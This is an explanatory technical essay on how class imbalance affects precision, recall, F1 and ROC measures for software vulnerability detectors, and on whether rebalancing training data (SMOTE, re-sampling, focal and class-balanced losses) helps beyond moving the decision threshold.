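# Precision and recall in vulnerability detection under class imbalance, and how to evaluate detectors of unsafe AI-generated code

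## What precision and recall measure when vulnerabilities are rare

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit, for instance to steal data or crash a program. Experts can find these flaws by reading code, but this is slow, so security teams also run detectors, which are programs that label code as vulnerable or not. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others are static analyzers, which examine code without running it, and many recent ones are language models that review code.

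Vulnerable code is usually rare. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of about one vulnerability in every 500 C functions for experienced developers, as a rough illustration rather than a measurement. Researchers call such a large difference between the numbers of vulnerable and secure samples class imbalance. It makes a detector harder to train. It also makes a detector harder to evaluate, because one that gets respectable test results may still not be worth using. Developers commonly respond by changing the mix of vulnerable and secure samples in the training data, or by changing the cut-off score at which the detector flags code. Researchers dispute whether changing the training mix achieves anything that changing the cut-off would not. AI-generated code complicates the dispute because vulnerabilities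 may be common in it.

### Inputs, scores and flags

A detector can examine a single function, a whole file, a code change, or a program slice (the lines relevant to one operation). In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three static analyzers (CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep) on 20,000 cases from C and C++ projects and counted only the warnings in files that a security fix had touched.

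Much of the research works with single functions, but as *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) points out, nobody can tell whether a function makes a program vulnerable without knowing the context in which the program calls it. When Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked the labels of existing datasets by hand for *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, they ran into this problem with race conditions and command injections, which often spread over several functions so that no single one is the vulnerable function.

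The unit a detector examines, such as a function or a file, also affects how rare flaws are. If one function in 500 is vulnerable and flaws occur independently, about 10% of files with 50 functions contain at least one flaw. Prevalence, the share of examined units that are vulnerable, therefore means little unless the reader knows the unit.

Most detectors compute a score for each piece of code and compare it with a threshold. Guo and colleagues' classifiers produce a probability between 0 and 1 and flag anything above 0.5. Tang and colleagues used the number of warnings from their static analyzers as the score and flagged every case with at least one. Language models often return only a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked their models to begin with a line stating "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". For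 six open models, they also recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as an answer to the same question, which gives a score. With a score, the user can move the threshold to choose among different pairs of error rates, while a verdict alone gives only one pair.

A score can still fail to distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. The yes/no score ranked the vulnerable function above the fixed one between 45% and 55% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

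### The four outcomes

Every judgement by a detector falls into one of four cells.

| | Code is vulnerable | Code is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Detector does not flag it | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable code that the detector flags. One minus recall is the false-negative rate.
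- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of secure code that the detector flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged code that is vulnerable.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all judgements that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when vulnerabilities are rare. If one sample in 100 is vulnerable, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions whose test set contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 secure functions, a prevalence of 2.7%. When they trained five language models on an older dataset, BigVul, and tested them on PrimeVul, accuracy was between 97.0% and 97.3%, but F1 was between 2% and 6%. A program that flagged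 nothing would have been more accurate than all five, at 97.32%. When they trained the same models on PrimeVul instead, F1 rose to between 18% and 21% but accuracy fell for every model, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the worse version each time.

F1 is zero for a detector that finds nothing, because recall is zero, but it can be misleadingly high for a detector that flags everything. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags every function in a test set of 435 vulnerable and 435 repaired functions. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67, even though its false-positive rate is 100%.

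Across seven language models and six sets of function pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions (rank correlation +0.86), but only weakly with the share of pairs it got right (+0.16). On their largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.672, but got only 11% of pairs right. Grok 4.3 got 25% right with a slightly lower F1 of 0.667.

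Static analyzers can produce the same pattern. Semgrep had the best F1, 0.478, of the seven analyzer configurations that Tang and colleagues tested. Its recall was 46.5% and its false-positive rate 47.9%, so it flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code.

### From prevalence to precision

Recall is a ratio within the vulnerable code, and the false-positive rate is a ratio within the secure code. Precision mixes the two groups, and so it depends on their relative size. To see how, take N pieces of code with prevalence p, and a detector with recall R and false-positive rate F. There are pN vulnerable pieces, of which the detector flags pRN. There are (1 − p)N secure pieces, of which it flags (1 − p)FN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

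precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec et al., 2020) derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem. As an example, suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate examines 100,000 functions at three prevalences: that of a balanced test set, that of PrimeVul, and one in 500.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Lift |
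|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 | 87.5% | 1.9 |
| 2.7% | 2,160 | 4,865 | 31% | 0.44 | 94.6% | 11.4 |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 160 | 4,990 | 3% | 0.06 | 95.0% | 15.5 |

The detector is the same in every row. On the balanced set, nearly every flag is correct. When only one sample in 500 is vulnerable, about 97% of flags are false alarms, even though accuracy is higher than on the balanced set.

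The last column gives the lift, which is precision divided by prevalence. A detector that flags code at random has a precision equal to the prevalence, so its lift is 1 and its flags carry no information. In the example, the lift rises as precision falls, approaching a ceiling of R/F, which is 16 here. At a prevalence of one in 500, almost all the flags are wrong, but a flagged function is still about 15 times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how much reviewing the person checking the flags can do.

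Equivalently, the odds that a flagged piece of code is vulnerable are p/(1 − p) multiplied by R/F. When vulnerabilities are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If one in 500 pieces of code is vulnerable and the false-positive rate is 5%, raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 3.1% to 3.9%. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false-positive rate has to fall from 5% to 0.16%.

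### Axelsson's base-rate argument

This point entered computer security through the study of intrusion detection, the automatic search for attacks in records of a computer system's activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they neglect the base rate, another name for prevalence.

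Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, producing 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, make 20 relevant records in a million, a prevalence of 0.00002. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% only reduces precision to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Several of the systems whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the scenario required.

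The argument depends on the arithmetic and on the assumption that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will stop checking alarms. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to support this assumption and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that even 50% false alarms would be too many. Axelsson acknowledged that the prevalence was also an assumption. The formula holds without either assumption, but both matter when applying the conclusion to code review, where a false alarm may take a minute or an afternoon to check.

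### What the formula assumes

The calculation holds R and F fixed while p changes. In Brabec and colleagues' terms, this assumes that the proportions of vulnerable and secure code change but the characteristics of the code within each class do not. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate such a case by removing a random half of the positive samples, which lowers precision but leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged.

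In practice, the mix rarely changes at random. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a related kind of detector, which reads the record of an AI agent's actions and flags sessions that an attacker has taken over. With 2% of sessions under attack, one of their detectors had a precision of 7.6%. When they kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of "hard negatives", a separate class of harmless sessions, among the negatives, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% because the change in harmless sessions changed the false-positive rate.

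It is easy to make the same mistake with code benchmarks. In many of them, the secure samples are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, and in PrimeVul's pairs the two versions share at least 80% of their text. A false-positive rate measured on such similar code probably doesn't predict the rate on ordinary functions well. If that rate is put into the formula with a realistic prevalence, the result looks precise but applies to conditions that were never tested.

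If the assumption holds, a test set need not have the same prevalence as the real world. Brabec and colleagues argue against discarding samples to match it. They recommend measuring R and F as exactly as possible, then computing precision for any prevalence of interest. They prove that the error in precision is no greater than the larger of the relative errors in R and F. But F is hard to measure accurately when false alarms are few. At a false-positive rate of 0.16%, a test on 1,000 secure functions yields one or two false alarms, so one more or less changes the estimate drastically.

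### Moving the threshold

Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of error rates. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise or stay level. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, describe how to trace all the operating points by sorting the test samples by score, moving the threshold through the list, and filling in the table of four outcomes at each step.

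The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and random scores produce a straight diagonal between them. The area under the curve, or ROC AUC, is the chance that a random vulnerable sample scores higher than a random secure one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All seven configurations in Tang and colleagues' study had ROC AUCs between 0.495 and 0.526, although their F1 scores ranged from 0.066 to 0.478.

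The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that its baseline, the result of random scores, is a flat line at the height of the prevalence. If the amount of secure code doubles, false positives and true negatives both double, so the ROC curve doesn't change. The precision-recall curve drops, because precision compares false positives with true positives. The detector in the worked example stays at the same point on the ROC plot, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 80%, but its precision is 94%, 31% or 3%, depending on the prevalence.

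Prevalence can even change which of two detectors looks better, as Brabec and colleagues show for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve. *DREA* (2026) gives a realistic example, a system that searches whole code repositories. The system had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 45% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, and 53% and 28% with GPT-5.2. On a balanced set, these rates give F1 values of 0.71 and 0.59, so DeepSeek-V3.2 looks clearly better. At a prevalence of 2.7%, the formula gives 0.089 and 0.091, so GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher, though both scores are poor.

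There is some disagreement about whether ROC or precision-recall curves suit rare vulnerabilities better. For a fixed test set, both contain the same information, and Davis and Goadrich prove that a detector whose ROC curve lies above another's throughout also has the higher precision-recall curve. But when two detectors' curves cross, the area under the ROC curve can favor one detector while the area under the precision-recall curve favors the other. In Davis and Goadrich's example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative samples, one ranking has the lower ROC AUC (0.813 against 0.875) but a far larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.514 against 0.038), because it places over half of the positives near the top of the list. That ranking is clearly better for someone with time to check only the first few flags.

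Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots for imbalanced data because of such cases. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that preference as a general rule. They show that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements in subpopulations where positives are more frequent. In code, those subpopulations might be projects with many known flaws, and a team whose project has few would gain little from those improvements.

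The area under either curve averages over thresholds that no one would use. A detector in use needs a single threshold. Its user can choose one by weighing the harm of a missed flaw against that of a false alarm, or by capping the false-positive rate and accepting the resulting recall. Ding and colleagues' Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) takes the second approach. It is the false-negative rate when the false-positive rate is capped, at 0.5% in their tests.

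## The case for rebalancing the training data

Choosing a threshold does not change a detector's scores. Researchers who favour rebalancing argue that a model scores code poorly when it trains on few vulnerable samples. They argue that it would score code better if it trained on a more even class mix, or with a loss function that gives vulnerable samples more weight.

### How secure code comes to dominate training

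Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Most vulnerability classifiers use cross-entropy loss. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of a sample, the loss for that sample is −log(q), which is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The training loss is the average over all N samples:

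loss = (1/N) × Σ −log(q)

Unweighted cross-entropy loss counts every sample equally, so each class counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that one function in 500 is vulnerable, and that a model ignores the code and gives every function a 0.2% probability of being vulnerable. Its average loss is only 0.014, whereas the lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the code on a balanced set is 0.69. Learning to recognise the rare vulnerabilities can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.014, and a model that never learns to do so will flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

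Guo and colleagues looked for this effect in two language models for code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They trained both on labelled functions and computed the test loss separately for each class. On functions from the messaging program Pidgin, CodeBERT's average loss was 3.43 for vulnerable functions and 0.00 for secure ones. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a probability of about 3% for the correct label. But only five of the roughly 1,300 test functions were vulnerable, so the overall average still looked excellent, at about 0.013.

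These losses were measured on test data, so they show how well the trained models perform, not which samples drove the training. Imbalance may also not be the only cause. CodeXGLUE, one of the datasets, has only 1.19 secure functions for every vulnerable one, yet CodeBERT's average loss on it was 1.37 for vulnerable code and 0.36 for secure code. Such a slight imbalance can hardly explain so large a gap, and vulnerable code may simply be harder to recognise.

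### ReVeal's argument

In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues named class imbalance as one of the main reasons detectors performed poorly outside the laboratory. They retrained published detectors on functions from Chromium and Debian, about 9% of which were vulnerable. Two detectors with published F1 scores of about 85% scored only about 15% on this data.

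They blamed duplicated samples, irrelevant features, poor separation between the classes, and imbalance. On imbalance, they argued that a detector trained on one class mix does badly when the real mix is different, and that a detector trained on a realistic mix tends to predict the larger class, so it misses many vulnerabilities.

Their own detector, ReVeal, represents each function as a graph of its syntax and data flow. A neural network condenses the graph into a vector, a list of numbers. ReVeal then balances the vectors with a method called SMOTE and trains a classifier on the result.

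### Copying, deleting and interpolating samples

The simplest way to balance a training set is random over-sampling, which copies randomly chosen vulnerable samples until the classes are equal in size. Random under-sampling deletes randomly chosen secure samples instead. One of Guo and colleagues' datasets, from the media player VLC, has 43 vulnerable and 6,113 secure functions. Over-sampling it would make each vulnerable function appear about 142 times, while under-sampling would keep 43 secure functions and delete more than 99%.

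Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that both methods have drawbacks. Duplicating samples slows training and encourages overfitting, in which a model memorises its training samples. Deleting samples loses examples that the model could have learned from. Guo and colleagues also tried a form of over-sampling that renames the local variables in each copy, so that the copies differ in their text but still compile.

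SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new samples instead of copying old ones. It first appeared in 2002. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, explain the motive with decision trees. If the minority samples are copies, a tree draws small, tight regions around them, and new minority samples can easily fall outside. SMOTE fills in the space between samples:

1. Take a minority sample x, written as a vector of feature values.
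2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other minority samples (the original version uses five).
3. Pick one of these neighbours, y, at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and add the point x + λ(y − x) to the training set as a new minority sample.

The new sample lies on the straight line between x and y. If x is (2, 10), y is (6, 2) and λ is 0.25, the new sample is (3, 8).

In a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, a point between two real patients probably describes a plausible patient, but a point between two vulnerable functions may not describe a vulnerable function. Suppose one feature counts how often a function releases a block of memory. A function that never releases it has a flaw, and so does one that releases it twice. The point halfway between them describes a function that releases it once, which is correct, but SMOTE would label it vulnerable. Other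 points between them may not correspond to any program, since no function releases memory 1.3 times. Guo and colleagues left SMOTE out of their experiments because the code it generated would probably be invalid.

ReVeal avoids part of this problem because it never turns its vectors back into code. It still assumes that any vector between those of two vulnerable functions also represents vulnerable code. It also applies SMOTE after the graph network has produced the vectors, so balancing can improve the final classifier but not the features it receives.

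Chakraborty and colleagues ran ReVeal 30 times each with and without SMOTE. On the Chromium and Debian data, SMOTE raised median recall from 15.1% to 60.9% and F1 from 22.4% to 41.3%, while precision fell from 46.2% to 30.9%. On a dataset with 45% vulnerable functions, F1 rose only from 61.4% to 64.4%. If class imbalance is the problem, rebalancing should help more when the data is more uneven, as it did here.

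The same figures imply that the false-positive rate on the Chromium and Debian data rose from about 2% to about 14%. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest turning SMOTE off if precision matters more than recall. They did not report ROC AUC, which would have helped to show whether ReVeal's scores had become better at separating vulnerable code from safe code or ReVeal was only flagging more code.

Better evidence on that point comes from outside software, in studies of tabular data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), describes a 2019 benchmark by Kovács that covered 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average ROC AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Moving a threshold cannot change ROC AUC, so the models did rank samples better in these cases. However, the benchmark used fairly weak learners.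 When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, which are stronger, SMOTE made no significant difference to ROC AUC.

### Changing the loss

Re-weighting keeps the training data as they are and changes how much each error counts. Mean false error, the most direct version, averages the loss within each class and then adds the two averages. With N_s secure and N_v vulnerable samples, it is:

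loss = (1/N_s) × Σ over secure samples of −log(q) + (1/N_v) × Σ over vulnerable samples of −log(q)

The two classes now count equally, however many samples each has. In the VLC data, one vulnerable function would weigh as much as 142 secure ones. Over-sampling to equal numbers has the same effect, because a function that appears 142 times adds its loss 142 times. The two methods minimise the same quantity, apart from a constant factor, so any difference in their results must come from how training proceeds. For example, models train on small batches, and without over-sampling most batches from VLC would contain no vulnerable function.

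Cui and colleagues thought that weighting by inverse class size overcorrects, because each new sample of a large class adds less information than the one before. In their model, each sample covers a region of size 1 in a space of size V. A new sample either falls entirely inside the region already covered and adds nothing, or falls outside and adds 1. The expected size of the covered region after n samples is the "effective number" of samples:

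E_n = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (V − 1)/V

The class-balanced loss divides the loss of each sample by the effective number for its class:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ) × −log(q)

Here n is the size of the sample's class. All samples have equal weight when β is 0, and the weights approach inverse class size as β approaches 1. With β = 0.9999, the value that Guo and colleagues used, a vulnerable function in the VLC data weighs about 107 times as much as a secure one, compared with 142 times under inverse class size.

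Focal loss ignores class size and looks at how difficult each sample is. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, developed it for programs that search images for objects. Such a program may check 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them empty. Each easy, empty location adds only a tiny loss, but together they can swamp the few that contain an object. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of samples that the model already gets right:

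loss = (1/N) × Σ −(1 − q)^γ × log(q)

With γ = 2, the usual setting, focal loss reduces a sample's loss by a factor of 100 relative to cross-entropy when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and by a factor of at most four when that probability is 0.5 or below. Suppose a model is 99% sure that each of 1,000 secure functions is secure, and gives one vulnerable function only a 10% chance of being vulnerable. The vulnerable function accounts for 19% of the total loss under cross-entropy and over 99% under focal loss.

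But focal loss gives the same boost to a badly misclassified secure function, so it does not by itself favour the vulnerable class. Lin and colleagues therefore added a separate class weight, α, in practice, but Guo and colleagues used the version without it.

### Seven remedies on C code

Guo and colleagues compared seven remedies on nine datasets of C functions, using both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Six remedies change the training, and the seventh moves the decision threshold afterwards. The table gives CodeBERT's results for those six on QEMU, which has 1.3 secure functions for every vulnerable one, and on a version of FFmpeg that has 26.

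| Training method | QEMU: precision | Recall | F1 | FFmpeg: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | 41% | 49% | 92% | 36% | 52% |
| Random under-sampling | 61% | 50% | 55% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Random over-sampling | 62% | 49% | 55% | 76% | 48% | 59% |
| Copies with renamed variables | 71% | 29% | 42% | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Mean false error | 55% | 71% | 62% | 34% | 73% | 47% |
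| Class-balanced loss | 55% | 76% | 64% | 39% | 73% | 51% |
| Focal loss | 93% | 10% | 17% | 90% | 55% | 68% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that, across all the datasets, focal loss was best for precision, mean false error and class-balanced loss were best for recall, and random over-sampling was best for F1. These tendencies have many exceptions. On QEMU, class-balanced loss had the highest F1, although flagging every function there would already give an F1 of about 60%. Over-sampling raised F1 in 10 of 16 comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in two.

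Some of the strongest evidence for rebalancing comes from over-sampling on QEMU, where CodeBERT's recall rose from 41% to 49% with almost no loss of precision. Lowering the decision threshold usually reduces precision, so the model seems to have become better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code rather than just flagging more code. But GraphCodeBERT's recall on the same data barely changed, from 53.0% to 53.1%.

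Under-sampling did worst on Pidgin, which has only 29 vulnerable functions in total. A balanced set from Pidgin can therefore contain at most 58 functions, and after under-sampling, both models found none of the vulnerable functions in the test set. But under-sampling raised CodeBERT's F1 on the nearly balanced QEMU and CodeXGLUE data.

Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The test sets contained five vulnerable functions for Pidgin, seven for VLC, eight for LibPNG and nine for Asterisk. Over-sampling raised GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Pidgin from 75% to 89% because the model found four of the five functions instead of three. Finding three out of five is compatible with a true recall between about 15% and 95%. Guo and colleagues also used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The only re-sampling tests with more than 1,000 vulnerable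 functions were on QEMU and CodeXGLUE, which had little imbalance to correct.

Rebalancing the classes could not fix some errors. CodeBERT kept missing a buffer overflow in Pidgin because the training data contained no vulnerability of that type, and copying the other vulnerable functions could not add one.

### Balanced training on Java code

In *Beyond the Data*, Lekeufack Foulefack, Djifack and Marchetto (2026) used larger datasets and repeated each experiment three times. Their four datasets contain between 2,642 and 115,600 Java functions. About 12% of the functions are vulnerable in three of the datasets and 29.5% in the fourth, SARD, which consists of synthetic code. They trained two detectors that read code as text (SVDet and LineVul) and two that read it as a graph (IVDetect and JLineVD). They tried under-sampling and a combined method that copies each vulnerable function at most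 once and then deletes secure functions until the two classes are the same size. They did not rebalance the test sets.

Under-sampling again lowered LineVul's precision and raised its recall, from 0.693 to 0.497 and from 0.673 to 0.718 respectively, according to the averages in the results table. The table's rows for the four datasets average to different starting values, 0.609 for precision and 0.688 for recall. With those values, both changes are smaller, but under-sampling still looks like a poor trade-off.

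The combined method did better, raising LineVul's precision on ProjectKB, a set of real-world code, from 0.556 to 0.828, while recall fell from 0.743 to 0.678. If balancing only made detectors flag more code as vulnerable, recall should have risen and precision should have fallen.

The paper's most striking claim is that re-sampling improved some results by more than 1,000%. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes:

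MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the labels, and −1 for one that is always wrong. IVDetect's average MCC rose from 0.031 to 0.404 with under-sampling and to 0.439 with the combined method. The rise from 0.031 to 0.439 is an increase of about 1,300%, but the percentage is that large only because the starting value was almost zero.

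Before re-sampling, IVDetect flagged nothing as vulnerable on three of the four datasets, although its reported recall was 0.500 and its MCC was 0.000. Lekeufack Foulefack and colleagues mention in their discussion that they average over both classes. A detector that labels everything secure has a recall of 0 on vulnerable code and 1 on secure code, which averages to 0.5. The precision figures confirm this. On SARD, 70.5% of functions are secure, so such a detector's precision averaged over both classes would be half of 0.705, or 0.352, which matches the reported precision.

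A detector that flags some vulnerable code is still an improvement on one that flags nothing. On ProjectKB, IVDetect's averages after under-sampling correspond to a recall of roughly 66% on vulnerable code and a false-positive rate of about 19%. These scores are not directly comparable with LineVul's, which must follow a different convention. LineVul has a recall of 1 on SARD but a precision of 0.782, and if recall were 1 for both classes, there would be no errors and precision would also be 1.

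The largest effect of rebalancing was on JLineVD, whose MCC on ProjectKB rose from 0.047 to 0.909 with the combined method. No threshold could produce an MCC that high unless the model's scores separated the two classes almost perfectly. Either balanced training produced this separation, or the original model's scores already had it and the threshold was badly wrong. We cannot tell which without ROC AUC values for both versions.

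Changing the loss helped less than re-sampling, but the comparison was not quite fair. Lekeufack Foulefack and colleagues used focal loss with a class weight α of 0.25, which they describe as prioritising the minority class. But their formula multiplies the loss on vulnerable functions by α and the loss on secure ones by 1 − α, so secure code received three times the weight. With this loss, IVDetect still had an MCC of zero on all three datasets where about 12% of functions were vulnerable.

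### Repairing the representation

A more recent paper, *MARGIN* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the usual remedies are superficial but still argues that imbalance damages what a model learns. It places the detector's internal vectors on the surface of a sphere. Each class, either secure code or one type of vulnerability, has a centre, and the detector assigns a function to the class with the nearest centre. In theory, balanced training spreads the centres evenly, but with imbalanced data the rare classes stay scattered and extend into their neighbours' regions. MARGIN measures how tightly each class clusters during training and adjusts the required separation accordingly.

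On ReposVul, a dataset of code from whole repositories, focal loss had a precision of 53% and a recall of 25%, while MARGIN had a precision of 48% and a recall of 44%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that focal loss, class-balanced loss and LDAM loss mostly trade precision against recall without improving the underlying representation. Their results also show that the known tendencies of these losses are unreliable. Class-balanced loss, which Guo and colleagues had recommended for recall, had the lowest recall of all the methods on ReposVul, at 21%.

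MARGIN's advantage comes only partly from its treatment of imbalance. On the BigVul dataset, it reached an F1 of 90.3%, compared with 83.3% for LDAM, the best of the three losses. MARGIN without the adaptive adjustments scored 86.6%, so the adjustments account for only about half of the lead. Ding and colleagues also found with PrimeVul that models trained on BigVul can fail on other code, so MARGIN may not perform as well outside BigVul.

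## The case that rebalancing only chooses a different trade-off

The opposing view is that class imbalance is not a problem in itself. A model trained on the original data can learn how likely each piece of code is to be vulnerable, and its user can then choose the probability threshold for flagging code. On this view, rebalancing the training data adds no knowledge about vulnerabilities and only makes the detector flag more code, so the user could get the same result by lowering the threshold.

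### The threshold that minimises cost

The argument comes from decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the rule of choosing the label with the lower expected cost. Let p now be the probability that a given piece of code is vulnerable, and π the prevalence. A false alarm has cost C_FP, a missed flaw has cost C_FN, and a correct judgement has cost zero.

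- Flagging the code is a mistake if the code is secure, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Leaving the code unflagged is a mistake if the code is vulnerable, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.1. Only this ratio matters. The prevalence does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it.

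Correct judgements also have costs, since a reviewer spends time on every flag. The formula still works if each error's cost is the extra cost compared with the correct judgement. Suppose a review takes one hour whether or not the code is vulnerable, and a missed flaw takes up 50 hours later. A false alarm then takes one hour more than leaving the secure code alone, and a missed flaw takes 49 hours more than catching it, so the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Elkan found that the costs published with a German credit dataset are wrong in this respect, because they include a cost for refusing a loan to a good customer but not for refusing one to a bad customer, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

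A threshold of 0.5 therefore implies that a missed flaw is no worse than a false alarm. If that were true, a detector that gives every function a 0.2% chance of being vulnerable should flag nothing, because almost every flag would be a mistake. If missed flaws are worse, the obvious remedy is a lower threshold.

### What under-sampling does to a probability

Under-sampling keeps all the vulnerable samples and a random fraction b of the secure ones. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) derives the effect of under-sampling on an ideal classifier, which returns the true probability for the data it was trained on.

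Imagine a large group of functions that all look the same to the classifier, and suppose that a share p of them is vulnerable. Under-sampling leaves that share untouched but reduces the secure share from 1 − p to b(1 − p). The proportion of vulnerable functions among those that remain is:

p_s = p / (p + b(1 − p))

The ideal classifier now returns p_s instead of p. If it still flags everything above 0.5, it flags code for which p is greater than b(1 − p), or equivalently:

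p > b / (1 + b)

For example, if a dataset has 32 secure functions for every vulnerable one, full balancing keeps one secure function in 32, so b is 1/32.

| Probability on the original data | Probability after full balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 3% (1/33) | 50% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 97% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scale corresponds to 1/33, or about 3%, on the original scale. Under the cost formula, that threshold is right only if a missed flaw is 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

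Full balancing always weights a missed flaw relative to a false alarm by the class ratio, which has nothing to do with the harm a flaw can do. A team that balanced both the VLC data (a ratio of 142) and the QEMU data (1.3) that Guo and colleagues used would implicitly treat a missed flaw in VLC as about 100 times as serious as one in QEMU, relative to a false alarm.

Elkan also worked out the correct amount of rebalancing: multiplying the number of secure samples by C_FP/C_FN makes a cutoff of 0.5 match the cost-based threshold. If a missed flaw costs ten times as much as a false alarm, that means keeping a tenth of the secure functions, whatever the prevalence. In the example, this leaves 3.2 secure functions for every vulnerable one. Giving each secure function a weight of one tenth has the same effect without discarding any data.

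Full balancing puts the cut at the prevalence π. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) notes that, with accurate probabilities, this threshold maximises balanced accuracy, a common measure that averages recall and the share of secure code left unflagged. The best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach, so a cut at 3% would be best for F1 only if that maximum were about 0.06.

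### Why the ranking stays the same

Whenever p rises, p_s rises too, so an ideal classifier ranks samples in the same order before and after under-sampling. In the example, flagging everything above 78% on the balanced scale selects the same functions as flagging everything above 10% on the original scale. The two classifiers therefore have the same operating points and identical ROC curves.

The same argument applies to random over-sampling and class weights, because both change the ratio of the classes without changing what the code in each class looks like. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that re-sampling, moving the threshold and changing the error costs produced classifiers that all lay on the same ROC curve, which is the predicted result.

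The argument does not cover SMOTE, which changes the distribution of vulnerable code by adding artificial vulnerable samples. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes the difference between SMOTE and random under-sampling in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a given kind of sample is in one class than in the other. SMOTE can distort this ratio, while random under-sampling leaves it unchanged on average but makes estimates of it noisier by reducing the number of samples.

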